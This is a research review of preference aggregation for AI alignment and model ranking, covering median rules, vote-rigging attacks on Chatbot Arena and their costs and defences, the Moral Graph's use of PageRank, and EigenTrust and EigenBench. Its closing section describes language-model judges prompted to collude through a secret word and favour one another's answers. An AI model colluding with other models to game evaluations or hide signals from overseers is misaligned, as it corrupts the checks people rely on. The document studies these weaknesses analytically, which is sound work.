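Here κ(i) is large if the pairs that annotator i judged reveal little about some of the policies the developer could choose. The possible gain shrinks as each annotator judges more pairs, but it does not disappear, because an estimation error can give a weight the wrong sign, and a false report might happen to correct that error.

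The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the developer can raise or lower each feature of the policy's average behaviour independently of the others. The second assumption is strong for a language model because, as *Aggregation* notes, a very helpful answer may unavoidably carry some risk of harm.

Using the median also reduces accuracy. Even with unlimited comparisons, the bound on lost reward contains a term proportional to √(d log(k/δ) / k), which shrinks only as the number of annotators grows. With limited comparisons, a second term includes an extra factor of k, even if all the annotators agree. The first term comes from a lemma that the median weight approaches the average as more annotators join. This holds for symmetric distributions but not skewed ones. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4, the median stays at −1 and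 the average at +1, however many annotators there are. The method then avoids a feature that would raise the total reward.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary training, which pools all comparisons without recording who made them. They show that, under linear preferences, the trained model has the same effect on everyone's expected welfare as a lottery that picks a random annotator for each query and follows that annotator's choice. If annotators make no random errors, this is strategyproof for the reason given above.

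The two results concern different methods. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise estimate how strongly each annotator feels, so annotators can gain by exaggerating, while pooled training without random errors counts only which answer each annotator prefers. The favourable result also holds only if the model gets the same mix of queries in training and in use, and chooses between two answers with the fitted probabilities. If a developer instead pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answer, ranking a rival last can again benefit an annotator, as the Borda column of the table shows.

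Such lotteries also ignore how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lotteries can therefore lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most others slightly prefer the opposite. This pattern did not occur in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, and the loss was limited.

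### Attacks while the data come in

An attacker with many accounts can manipulate a ranking without exploiting anyone's incentives. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who inserts false comparisons while a developer is still collecting genuine ones. The attacker cannot change earlier votes, sees only some of the data, and does not know what will come next. At each step, an algorithm selects the comparisons that move the result most efficiently towards the attacker's chosen ranking.

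They tested this attack on Rank Centrality and HodgeRank, the least-squares method. In simulations with ten options, it usually put the attacker's choice first under both methods. It usually produced the attacker's full order under HodgeRank but not under Rank Centrality, perhaps because the stationary distribution of a walk is harder to control. This difference did not hold consistently on real data. On votes from an Irish election, the attack produced the full order under both methods. On comparisons of people's ages in photographs, it put the chosen photograph first under both, but neither method was consistently better at protecting the rest of the order.

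In the simulations and the photograph test, the attacker could add up to about half as many comparisons as the genuine data contained, but in the election only about 5% as many. Simpler attacks under the same limits, such as adding random comparisons, mostly failed to put the chosen option first.

### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes the ranking. A high rank is valuable publicity, so model developers have a motive to cheat. Hiding the models' names is meant to prevent this, but their answers have recognisable patterns. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a simple classifier, based on word counts, that could tell with over 95% accuracy whether a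 given model had written an answer.

In simulations based on the site's past votes, moving a model up or down one place usually took fewer than 1,000 false votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. The attacker would have to enter about 206,000 prompts to cast them, because the site picks models at random and the target rarely appears. Low-ranked models had fewer votes and were easier to move. The last of 129 models rose four places with 381 false votes.

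In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient attack that uses every vote, including those on pairs without the target model. This works because the Bradley–Terry model violates independence of irrelevant matches. A false vote against the model just above the target lowers that model's score, and a false vote for a model that the target has often beaten raises the target's score. With 20,000 false votes added to about 1.7 million real ones, targets rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target. In one test, the target rose five or six places without appearing in any of the attacker's pairs.

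Leaderboards for image generators have a similar weakness. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) estimates that an attacker could identify which of 22 models made an image with about 85% accuracy, for about $5.40 per image.

These results show what an attacker could do, not that anyone has done it. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking, and it already had some defences that the simulations left out. But small changes in the data can matter even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) searches for the most influential votes, removes them and refits the Bradley–Terry model. Removing a handful of votes can be enough to change which models rank at the top.

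### Raising the price of a vote

The most direct defence is to make false votes expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives the cost of an attack that needs N actions, when each account may take at most m:

cost = (N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the classifier

Without any defences, the attack costs about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier. Requiring a login tied to a phone number or social media profile, which honest users usually have already, makes each account more expensive. Capping each account's activity means the attacker needs more accounts. With a cap of 100 prompts per account, the attack on first place would take 2,060 accounts. Tests that distinguish humans from bots make each action more expensive, although automated tools can sometimes solve them.

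These measures work only if accounts are hard to buy in bulk and honest users accept the inconvenience. Logins may change who votes and how, and a low cap limits how much the most active honest users can contribute. A company that can pay thousands of real people to vote can get around all of these defences.

### Judging votes by their pattern

A leaderboard's operator can also look for accounts whose votes would be unlikely from an ordinary user. Attackers can evade this check because the published ranking shows what ordinary votes look like. They can vote in line with it when their target is absent and vote dishonestly only when the target appears. To catch them, the operator can publish slightly altered scores, which the attackers' votes would then follow. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the public ranking less accurate.

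Min and colleagues found that mixing in about 20% normal votes reduced the detection rate for one version of their attack to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. When they discarded any vote for a model that the existing scores gave less than a 30% chance of winning, their attacks still raised the target by six or seven places. Such a filter relies on the existing scores being roughly right, so it also discards sincere votes that could correct a wrong score.

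Another approach, used by X's Community Notes system for adding context to posts, gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. *Aggregation* describes the system's model, which explains each rating by how generous the rater is, how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, and how good the note is apart from viewpoint. The system publishes a note only if its estimated quality is high enough, so a note cannot qualify with support from one camp alone. This makes it harder for a single faction to win by numbers, but it assumes that attackers cannot build convincing voting histories in both camps.

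Anonymous users also pose a difficulty because developers can't bind them by contract or give them test questions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting their votes using known differences in quality between models. The method assumes that reliable users tend to prefer the stronger model, so users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style may lose influence.

Any such weighting can change the result even when nobody is cheating. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators from human-feedback data reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many of the removed answers were not genuine preferences. If so, the filter improves the data, but whoever applies it is still choosing whose judgments count.

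### Honest majorities and medians

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) presents a filter designed for Rank Centrality. It first shows that if a fixed fraction of voters is malicious, the walk's error can persist however much data a developer collects. In a simulation with 200 options, about 30% of the voters always chose the weaker option, and the resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the true one.

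Their filter has a random group of voters compare one option with all its rivals and looks for patterns of answers far from the group's median. If too many voters deviate in the same way, it removes them before the walk is run. The error tends to zero as the number of options grows, provided each pair gets enough comparisons and malicious voters remain a clear minority. The theoretical version would remove voters only with more than 10²¹ options, but a version with looser thresholds roughly halved the error in the simulations.

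No method can do better once half of the voters are malicious. Suppose half vote according to one set of strengths and half according to a very different one. The data are the same whichever half is honest, so no algorithm can determine which set is true.

The filter also assumes that all honest voters share the same underlying strengths, but annotators with different values do not. A minority that sincerely prefers cautious answers could look just like colluding accounts, so the filter might remove it.

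The median rule works when people disagree, but it requires one account per person. If 51 annotators give a feature a positive weight and 49 give it a negative one, the median is positive. Three fake accounts reporting negative weights make it negative, though no annotator could have done this by exaggerating. A strategyproof rule is therefore not necessarily sybilproof, and a developer who uses a median still has to check identities.

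## PageRank over human values: the moral graph

Moral Graph Elicitation asks people which values an AI model should consider when it answers, and uses PageRank to choose among the values they name. Reward models and the median rule instead learn from annotators' comparisons of finished outputs. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes the method as a way to build an alignment target, which it defines as a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective.

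### From an interview to a winning value

Klingefjord and colleagues reject a simple vote on values for two reasons. People live in different circumstances, so a value that suits one context may not suit another. People also revise their values as they learn, and an average would hold back those who have learned most. The procedure therefore collects contexts and revisions along with the values themselves:

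1. A participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot and says what the chatbot should consider in its reply.
2. An interviewer run by GPT-4 asks about the participant's past choices, or about people they admire, until it can write a "values card". The card lists what someone with this value pays attention to when choosing.
3. A language model merges cards that direct attention to the same things.
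4. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants judge whether the person in each story became wiser.
5. If a majority agrees that the move was a gain in wisdom, an edge runs from the first value to the second. It carries a label for the context it applies to, such as advising someone in distress.
6. PageRank scores the values in each context, and the value with the highest score wins.

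The interviewer follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in counting as values only criteria that matter to a person beyond the choice at hand. Someone who wants to reconnect with a friend over dinner may look for a restaurant that is open and feels intimate, but only intimacy expresses a value. The interviewer also tries to find the values behind slogans. If a participant says "her body, her choice", it asks what good thing the slogan protects.

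One value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might clarify what was really important about the other, or balance it against further concerns.

In one story GPT-4 wrote about parenting, a person moves from a value called *Inspiring Discipline* to one called *Igniting Curiosity* after realising that curiosity can be the stronger motive. The story presents both values as ways to foster achievement and growth. Participants agreed that the person had become wiser, so the graph has an edge from the first value to the second. They did not rank *Igniting Curiosity* against a value about a healthy family environment, because the two address different concerns.

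### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who plays on his computer instead of doing his homework, and a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended the interview with a values card.

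The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 edges. It contained one small cycle, whose edges the researchers ignored when they ranked the values. They expect cycles where a question is really about who wins and who loses. They have no method for resolving these cycles, and suggest a vote or separate models for different groups instead.

An earlier account of the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), describes further filters. All three authors belong to the institute, a research organisation, and OpenAI funded the trial. The institute's researchers dropped an edge if a substantial minority of participants thought it should run the other way, or if the answers were too evenly spread among a gain in wisdom, a loss, an unrelated concern and "not sure". Of the 71 candidate edges with enough votes at that stage, they dropped only two because participants disagreed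 about the direction.

This is a striking amount of agreement on such divisive questions, but GPT-4 may have contributed to it. GPT-4 selected which values to connect and wrote each story to make the move sound like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. There were also few votes. Each participant judged three stories, so there were at most 1,500 judgments, or 15 per edge on average.

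The researchers showed each participant their own value next to two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Of those asked, 89% said their value's position was fair. This is evidence that participants accepted individual edges, but since they saw only their value's immediate neighbours, it is little indication of whether they would accept the values that PageRank put first. The procedure also scored higher in follow-up surveys than a method in which people vote on short statements of principle for a chatbot.

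### The case for transitive votes

PageRank lets judgments build on one another. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design document from August 2023, gives the fullest argument for this. Suppose Alice considers Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty considers Carla's value wiser than her own. Alice has in effect endorsed Betty's judgment on this subject, so Alice's vote can also count towards Carla's value. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to recruiting for an unusual job. One could ask everyone in the world to vote for a candidate, or ask everyone to refer the best person they know and then follow the chain of referrals. The second method can find an expert whom few voters have heard of.

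The argument depends on Betty herself preferring Carla's value. In the August 2023 design, she would, because participants compared other people's values with their own. In the trial, however, the software selected values from other participants that were similar to each participant's own concerns, and the participant judged stories about them. The edge from Betty's value to Carla's then records the majority view of those asked, who may not have included Betty. Alice's confidence in Betty gives her no particular reason to trust that majority.

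One can still defend transitive votes by assuming that wisdom is transitive, so that if Betty's value improves on Alice's and Carla's improves on Betty's, Carla's improves on Alice's. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption seems to hold for at least one step, citing the 89% of participants who accepted their value's position. But accepting a neighbouring value as wiser involves only one edge, and testing transitivity would require asking Alice about Carla's value, which is two edges away.

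The researchers also tested whether PageRank brings expertise to the top without anyone naming the experts in advance. For the abortion question, they counted participants as experts if they had considered having an abortion. A language model found 60 interviews in which participants mentioned this experience. These interviews produced 20 distinct values, and the most common, *Informed Autonomy*, came up in 22% of the interviews (about 13). As the researchers added edges from more participants, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly under a count of direct votes.

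This is what the argument for transitive votes predicts, and the researchers chose the value for its popularity among experts, not for its final rank. But it is only one value on one question. Most of the experts' interviews led to one of the other 19 values, and the researchers do not report how the ranks of those values changed. If some of them fell, or if values with no link to experience rose just as often, PageRank would not be selecting for expertise. A stronger test would compare all 20 of the experts' values with those of participants who lacked the experience, on several questions. Relevant experience is also only a rough sign of wisdom, since people with the same experience can draw opposite lessons from it.

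### When a second objection helps

The moral graph is a comparison graph because the participants rank values and are not ranked themselves. An edge from one value to another means that the second can replace the first, so it counts against the first, as a defeat does in tennis.

In a graph without cycles, where no path from a value leads back to it, judgments against a value don't affect its score, because PageRank satisfies the edge deletion axiom.

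Suppose five values point to X, meaning that participants consider X wiser than each of them. Participants also consider Y wiser than X. Every value has a starting weight of 1, and the decay factor is 0.85. The table shows how further judgments affect the ranking.

| Judgments | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is wiser than five other values, and Y is wiser than X | 5.25 | 5.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
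| Z is also wiser than X | 5.25 | 3.23 | 3.23 | 1.00 |
| W is also wiser than both Y and Z | 5.25 | 3.23 | 3.23 | 6.49 |

In the first row, the transitive votes work as intended. X has five incoming edges and Y has only one, so X would win a count of direct votes, but Y inherits most of X's support and comes first. In the second row, participants also judge that Z improves on X. X's score stays at 5.25, but Y and Z now share the support that X passes on, so the additional judgment against X moves it from second place to first.

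This result conflicts with the meaning of the edges. Klingefjord and colleagues define a wiser value as one that makes the other unnecessary in its context. In the second row, participants agreed on two separate replacements for X, but PageRank still selects X to guide the model.

Changing the decay factor would not help. If X passes half of its support to each of two values that have no other support, X stays ahead of both at every decay factor below 1, even if only one value points to X. Weighting the edges by votes would rarely help either. In the example, Y or Z would have to receive more than 95% of X's support to overtake X.

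In the last row, participants find a value that improves on both Y and Z, so the divided support combines and the new value wins. The institute reports many places in its graph where two sides agree that a third value is wiser than either of theirs, and PageRank can work well there. The problem arises where a popular value has several improvements and no single value improves on all of them.

Y does not always win, even with a single judgment against X. In the first row, Y leads only because the decay factor is above 0.8. The August 2023 design has a setting for how far to move from values with broad direct support towards values that participants consider wiser, described there as a possible trade-off between democratic legitimacy and wisdom. PageRank's decay factor has a similar effect, because a higher factor lets more support travel up the chain.

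### What the trial's method implies

The trial met the conditions for this problem. The Meaning Alignment Institute says it does not create edges that would form loops, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the edges of the one cycle they found. The graph they ranked was therefore acyclic, and no judgment against a value could lower its score. The August 2023 design describes transitive votes as "especially fair" on acyclic graphs, but judgments against a value have the least effect on its PageRank score in those graphs.

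Both accounts of the trial omit the decay factor and whether the edges were weighted. These choices affect the order of the values, but they cannot make a value's score depend on its outgoing edges. PageRank programs also need a rule for values with no outgoing edges. The usual rule sends the surfer to a random node, which multiplies all scores by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged.

It is unclear whether the problem changed any of the trial's winners. The graph had more edges than values, so some values must have had at least two outgoing edges, though these may have belonged to different contexts. The researchers do not report how often a winning value had been judged less wise than another, but anyone with the graph could check by looking for edges that leave the winners.

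GPT-4 also influences which values lose support in this way, and can affect which value wins, because it chooses the pairs that participants compare. It groups values that might be wiser or less wise versions of one another and writes stories only for pairs within a group. If it never pairs X with Z, participants cannot create the second edge, and Y stays in first place.

Merging the cards has a similar effect, because PageRank with equal starting weights counts values, not the people who hold them. Suppose seven values point to X, and X points only to Y. X then scores 6.95 and Y scores 6.91. If the language model merges two of the seven values into one, Y leads instead, with 6.19 to X's 6.10. In the trial, 95% of participants felt that their merged card represented them well, but this does not settle how finely to divide values when counting them.

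A simple fix would be to consider only values that no other value has replaced, and use PageRank to choose among them. An acyclic graph always has at least one such value. In the second row of the table, this would exclude X and leave Y and Z tied for first. Rank Centrality, which does not normalise away a value's losses, would also favour Y and Z. If each edge counts as one vote and each side of every comparison gets one imaginary win, Y and Z each score twice as high as X.

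With this repair, a single edge would be enough to exclude a value with wide support, and the average edge in the trial was based on at most about 15 judgments. A designer would probably want more judgments on the edges that leave a leading value before relying on them.

### Slogans and deliberate manipulation

Klingefjord and colleagues call an alignment target robust if a resourceful outsider would find it hard to influence, but they tested something narrower. A language model rated how ideological each participant's first reply was. The researchers found no correlation between these ratings and participants' later answers on whether their values expressed what they cared about.

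That is evidence that the interview does not alienate people with strong political views, but it does not show that they, or anyone directing them, would fail to influence the graph. The researchers say they mean robustness against well-meaning participants, and they leave malicious ones to later work.

One published interview also raises doubts about how the cards represent people. When asked about abortion, a participant called it murder, and the interviewer eventually produced a card called *Religious Adherence*, about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that it should apply only to Christians, because encouraging other faiths would violate their own. The interviewer replied that the card concerned only how the chatbot would treat this participant, who then accepted it but repeated that it should apply only to fellow Christians. But the project aimed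 for a single model for everyone, and the card contains no such restriction. The interview turned a divisive statement into one that others could share, partly by dropping a condition the participant had insisted on.

An attacker with fake accounts could try to manipulate the graph by submitting many slightly different values that participants are likely to judge less wise than a chosen one, since each new card brings its own starting weight. The software selects stories close to each participant's own value, so the attacker could also influence which stories the accounts receive. With about 15 votes per edge, a handful of accounts could then create enough disagreement to remove an edge. The interview makes each account more work to run, but a language model could answer the questions.

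### From a graph to a trained model

Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the moral graph. Instead, they show a conversation in which GPT-4 looks up values from the graph and uses them to write its replies. For training, they suggest having a model write several answers to a question, looking up the winning value for the context, and asking people or another model to rate how well each answer follows that value. These ratings could then train a reward model. Another option is to write one answer for each relevant value and rank the answers by their values' positions in the graph. In either case, an error in the PageRank order would pass directly into the training data.

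They were already working on a larger graph and planned to train a model on it. In *Wise AI*, the grant page for the next stage, Klingefjord proposed generating synthetic data based on the same theories of moral learning, training an open model and having crowd workers evaluate it. He warned that a moral graph might need to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods. The Meaning Alignment Institute listed the project as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph". A graph built from a language model's judgments can cover many more situations, but its edges no longer show what a population agrees on.

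The Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B* in 2024. According to its model card, the developers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic conversations about harmful, difficult and exploratory questions. For each question, a series of prompts led a language model to identify what was important to consider and then write an answer with those considerations in mind. The finished model marks which parts of its answers reflect which values. The procedure described there includes no participant votes, moral graph or PageRank, so the model is a test of values cards but not of the method for choosing among them.

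Later work has focused on larger institutions. In June 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute outlined an economic mechanism meant to help people flourish after the arrival of human-level AI. In December, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025), whose many authors include Klingefjord and Lowe, proposed aligning AI systems and institutions together using "thick models of value". A direct test of the moral graph would train one model on the values that PageRank selects and another on the values with the most direct votes, then ask participants which model behaves more wisely. No one appears to have made this comparison.

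## Judges weighted by how they are judged: EigenTrust and EigenBench

In the moral graph, support for one value also counts towards the values that people consider wiser. Similarly, if voters who do something well are also good at recognising it in others, their votes should count for more. EigenTrust used this idea in 2003 to rank the users of file-sharing networks, and EigenBench now uses it to rank language models that judge one another. Both work on peer graphs, where the voters are also the ones being ranked.

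### Votes from reliable peers

Users of early file-sharing networks often received fake or damaged files from strangers. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed giving every user, or "peer", a trust score based on everyone's past downloads. For each other peer j, peer i counts the good files it received from j and subtracts the bad ones. It then replaces negative results with zero and divides each result by the total, which gives shares c(i, j) that add up to one. If i's results are 6 for X, 2 for Y and −3 for Z, the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Dividing by the total stops a malicious peer from giving its friends unlimited trust. However, Z gets the same share as a peer that i has never downloaded from.

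The score of peer j is

t(j) = (1 − a) × [sum of t(i) × c(i, j) over all peers i] + a × p(j)

This is PageRank with weighted edges and a restart probability of a. Restarts go only to trusted seeds, and p sets how the starting weight is divided among them. Kamvar and colleagues call the seeds "pre-trusted peers" and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. They weight each peer's opinion by that peer's own score, arguing that peers who are honest about their files are also likely to be honest in rating others.

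In simulations of the method, malicious peers always sent fake files and vouched for one another. With 40% of the peers malicious, about 87% of downloads were fake when users picked sources at random, compared with about 10% when trust scores guided the choice. Most of the remaining fakes came from mistakes by honest users. This result depended on the seeds, because without them the malicious peers greatly raised their scores by vouching for one another.

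A more effective attack exploited the premise itself. Some malicious peers acted as spies, who sent only good files, earned high scores, and then gave all their trust to partners who sent fakes. The attackers had to supply about 400 good files to spread about 5,000 fake ones, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed good and fake files. EigenTrust cannot detect that the spies supplied good files but judged dishonestly, because it uses one score for both roles.

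### A majority that approves of itself

In his 2014 blog essay *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied similar mathematics to ethics. He proposed that a moral person is someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. This definition is circular, like PageRank's, and the same calculation resolves it. Everyone starts with equal credit and earns more by cooperating with people who have credit, and the process repeats until each person's share of the credit stops changing.

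Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark tried this on computer programs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to betray the other although both do better if they cooperate. When cooperation was scored from 0 to 1, a program that always cooperated came first. When it was scored from −1 to 1, which rewards players for punishing bad ones, the same program ranked below the median. Choosing the scale is therefore a moral choice. Aaronson credits this objection to Rebecca Goldstein's book *Plato at the Googleplex*, in which Plato raises it against an engineer who thinks PageRank has solved the problem of justice. Aaronson agrees that such a method cannot be the ultimate basis of morality, but thinks it could still be useful, as Google's ranking is.

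He also describes a society in which 98% of people are kind to one another and cruel to the other 2%, who are likewise kind to one another and cruel to the majority. The two groups differ only in size, but on both scales the majority rates as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil. For example, suppose there are 100 people and, for simplicity, everyone counts as cooperating with themselves. On the scale from 0 to 1, each member of the majority has 98 credits after one round and 9,604 after two, while each member of the minority has 2 and then 4.

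EigenTrust's shares would prevent this result. Each member of the majority would give 1/98 of their trust to each person in the group, so if everyone started with one credit and there were no restarts, everyone would still have one credit. But real groups usually give outsiders some trust, and then the group that gives less away gains, as the earlier two-group formula shows.

Another problem, which the computer scientist Luca Trevisan raised in the comments, is that the calculation cannot distinguish a crime syndicate that most people hate for its crimes from an equally large minority that they hate only for being different, if both respond with hostility. Aaronson proposes recording who started each conflict and what they knew about the other person, which a table of who approves of whom does not show.

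### How models judge one another

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, use EigenTrust to measure how closely language models follow a list of written criteria, called a constitution. One of their constitutions, for example, describes universal kindness in eight criteria, such as considering everyone whom a response might affect. Chang and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It works as follows:

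1. Two models answer the same question without seeing the constitution.
2. Another model, acting as judge, reads the constitution and comments on each answer separately, without knowing who wrote it.
3. For each criterion, the judge picks the better answer or declares a tie.
4. The judge repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If its preference reverses, the comparison counts as a tie.
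5. A variant of the Bradley–Terry model turns these judgments into a table of how much each judge trusts each model.
6. The stationary distribution of a random walk on this table gives the scores.

In the Bradley–Terry variant, each model has a separate strength s(i, j) in the eyes of each judge i. The logarithm of this strength is the product of two lists of numbers, one describing what the judge pays attention to and one describing the answers of model j. Judges can therefore interpret the same constitution differently. The variant also gives each judge a tendency to declare ties, λ(i). Judge i prefers j to k, prefers k to j, or declares a tie with probabilities in the ratio

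s(i, j) : s(i, k) : λ(i) × √(s(i, j) × s(i, k))

With strengths of 3 and 1 and λ = 1, the stronger model wins 52% of the time, loses 17% and ties 30%.

The trust T(i, j) is then the probability that judge i would pick j's answer as the best if all N models answered the same question, with a random choice between two answers that tie for best:

T(i, j) ∝ s(i, j) + ½ λ(i) × [sum of √(s(i, j) × s(i, k)) over all k other than j]

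Each judge's values add up to one, and the scores satisfy

t(j) = sum of t(i) × T(i, j) over all judges i

The method can be pictured as each judge handing the job to the model whose answer it liked best. A model's score is the share of time it spends as judge. Dividing each judge's trust by its total does not cause the problem it caused on comparison graphs, because an edge here records approval rather than defeat.

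Unlike EigenTrust, the standard version of EigenBench has no trusted seeds and no restarts. The scores are still unique because every T(i, j) is positive.

### Scores for eight models

Chang and colleagues compared eight models on three constitutions, using about 30,000 comparisons for each and 1,000 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They report scores as 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(N × t), so an equal share gives a score of 1500.

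| Model | Universal kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 |

A model's score also determines the weight of its vote. On deep ecology, Kimi K2's vote counts 1.8 times as much as it would if all votes were equal, but on conservatism it counts 0.7 times as much. For kindness, the weights range from 0.69 to 1.34, which shifts only about 10% of the total voting weight from the five lower-scoring models to the top three. Equal votes would therefore give similar scores unless those three judge very differently from the rest.

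The results differ from the models' ratings of themselves. When eight models rated their own kindness from 1 to 7, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score and Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score, but the other comparisons place Claude third and Grok sixth.

Rewording a constitution had little effect on scores. When each of five models wrote its own version of the conservatism criteria from the same ten principles, no model's score had a standard deviation above 16 points across the versions, and no model gained a visible advantage from writing the criteria. The choice of questions mattered more. On questions that volunteers had put to a chatbot, Grok 4 scored 91 points higher for kindness than on the Reddit questions, and GPT 4.1 dropped from third to last of five. A score therefore measures average behaviour on a particular kind of question and could miss rare but serious failures.

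In another test, five models each played five roles, such as a Taoist or a corporate assistant. The role explained 79% of the variation in kindness scores and the underlying model explained 21%, which suggests that models keep some of their own tendencies when prompted to behave differently.

### Checking character training

Developers can also use such scores to check whether training has given a model the intended character. Chang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to follow a "loving" constitution. They compared it with the original model, the original prompted to follow the same constitution, and three other small models. The trained version scored 1573 and the prompted one 1579, while the unprompted original came last with 1426.

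This is what successful training should produce, but the two loving versions were also judges, and together they held 52% of the voting weight. Their combined score would be the same if all six judges gave the pair 52% of their trust, or if the other four trusted all six models equally and the pair gave itself 69%. The second explanation seems less likely, since the trained model had learned to write loving answers, which any judge might detect. Recomputing the scores with only the other four models as judges would settle which explanation is right.

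### Recovering an exam ranking without the answers

There is no correct kindness ranking to check the results against, so Chang and colleagues also tested the method on GPQA, a benchmark of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged which of two other answers was right, without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with the ranking by the models' actual scores, so it put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. A random ranking would do this well about once in 200,000 attempts.

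The ranking was much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ordering the strong ones. It correctly placed the top nine above the other six, and misordered only one pair among those six. The other 11 misordered pairs were all among the top nine, where the correlation was 0.39. The model with the third-best exam result came eighth, and the one with the fourth-best came first.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether weighted votes are better than equal ones. An equal share would be 0.067, and the models' weights ranged from 0.048 to 0.076, so weighting shifted only 4.5% of the total. Almost all of the success must come from combining many judges and from the judges' ability to recognise correct answers. The premise is also unusually likely to hold on an exam, because choosing between two answers takes much the same knowledge as answering the question, whereas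 recognising kindness and being kind may be less closely related.

### Seven human judges

To check the models' judgments of kindness, seven people, including some of the researchers, each compared the eight models' answers to about 50 questions. Chang and colleagues fitted a list of eight trust values to each person's judgments and to each model's. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the absolute differences between their lists. The average distance was 0.3133 between two humans and 0.3130 between a human and a model. Chang and colleagues concluded that models approximate human judgments about as well as humans approximate one another.

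However, the printed formula for the human average divides by all 49 ordered pairs, including seven in which a person is compared with themselves. Those seven distances are zero. If the calculation followed the formula, the average over the 42 real pairs is

0.3133 × 49 / 42 ≈ 0.366

After the correction, humans were about 14% closer to the models than to one another, which strengthens the literal claim. Random error probably explains part of this difference, because each person gave only about 400 judgments and a distance between two people includes both people's errors.

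These distances are not small. The kindness scores in the table above differ from a complete tie of eight equal shares by a total of only 0.19, which is less than the distance between a typical human and a typical model. The comparison shows that models are no further from people than people are from one another, on a question where people disagree a good deal. Including a judge that declares every pair a tie would be more informative, since such a judge might also be fairly close to everyone.

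### Colluding with a secret word

A developer could try to defeat the anonymity by training a model to put a secret signal in its answers and favour any answer that contains it. Chang and colleagues simulated this with GPT 4.1 Mini. They began with three honest roles (neutral, corporate and Taoist) and added up to five identical colluders, instructed to use the word "plebeian" and prefer answers that included it.

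The colluders' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. The honest roles' scores stayed fairly stable, even when colluders were in the majority. But the researchers adjusted those three scores to their group's average, so the stability mainly concerns how the honest roles compare with one another. The colluders also sometimes ignored their instructions. Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful prompt would let colluders dominate the ranking once they formed a majority.

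The earlier formula for two groups suggests that strict colluders would not need a majority. Suppose there are three honest judges and two colluders. The honest judges treat all five alike and so give the colluders 40% of their trust, while the colluders give themselves 95%. The colluders' share of the total score is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. If all five votes counted equally, it would be 62%. As the share of trust the colluders give themselves approaches 100%, their share of the score under EigenBench also approaches 100%, however few they are. Even a single model could do this, because the procedure draws judges from the whole population, so a model can judge its own answers.

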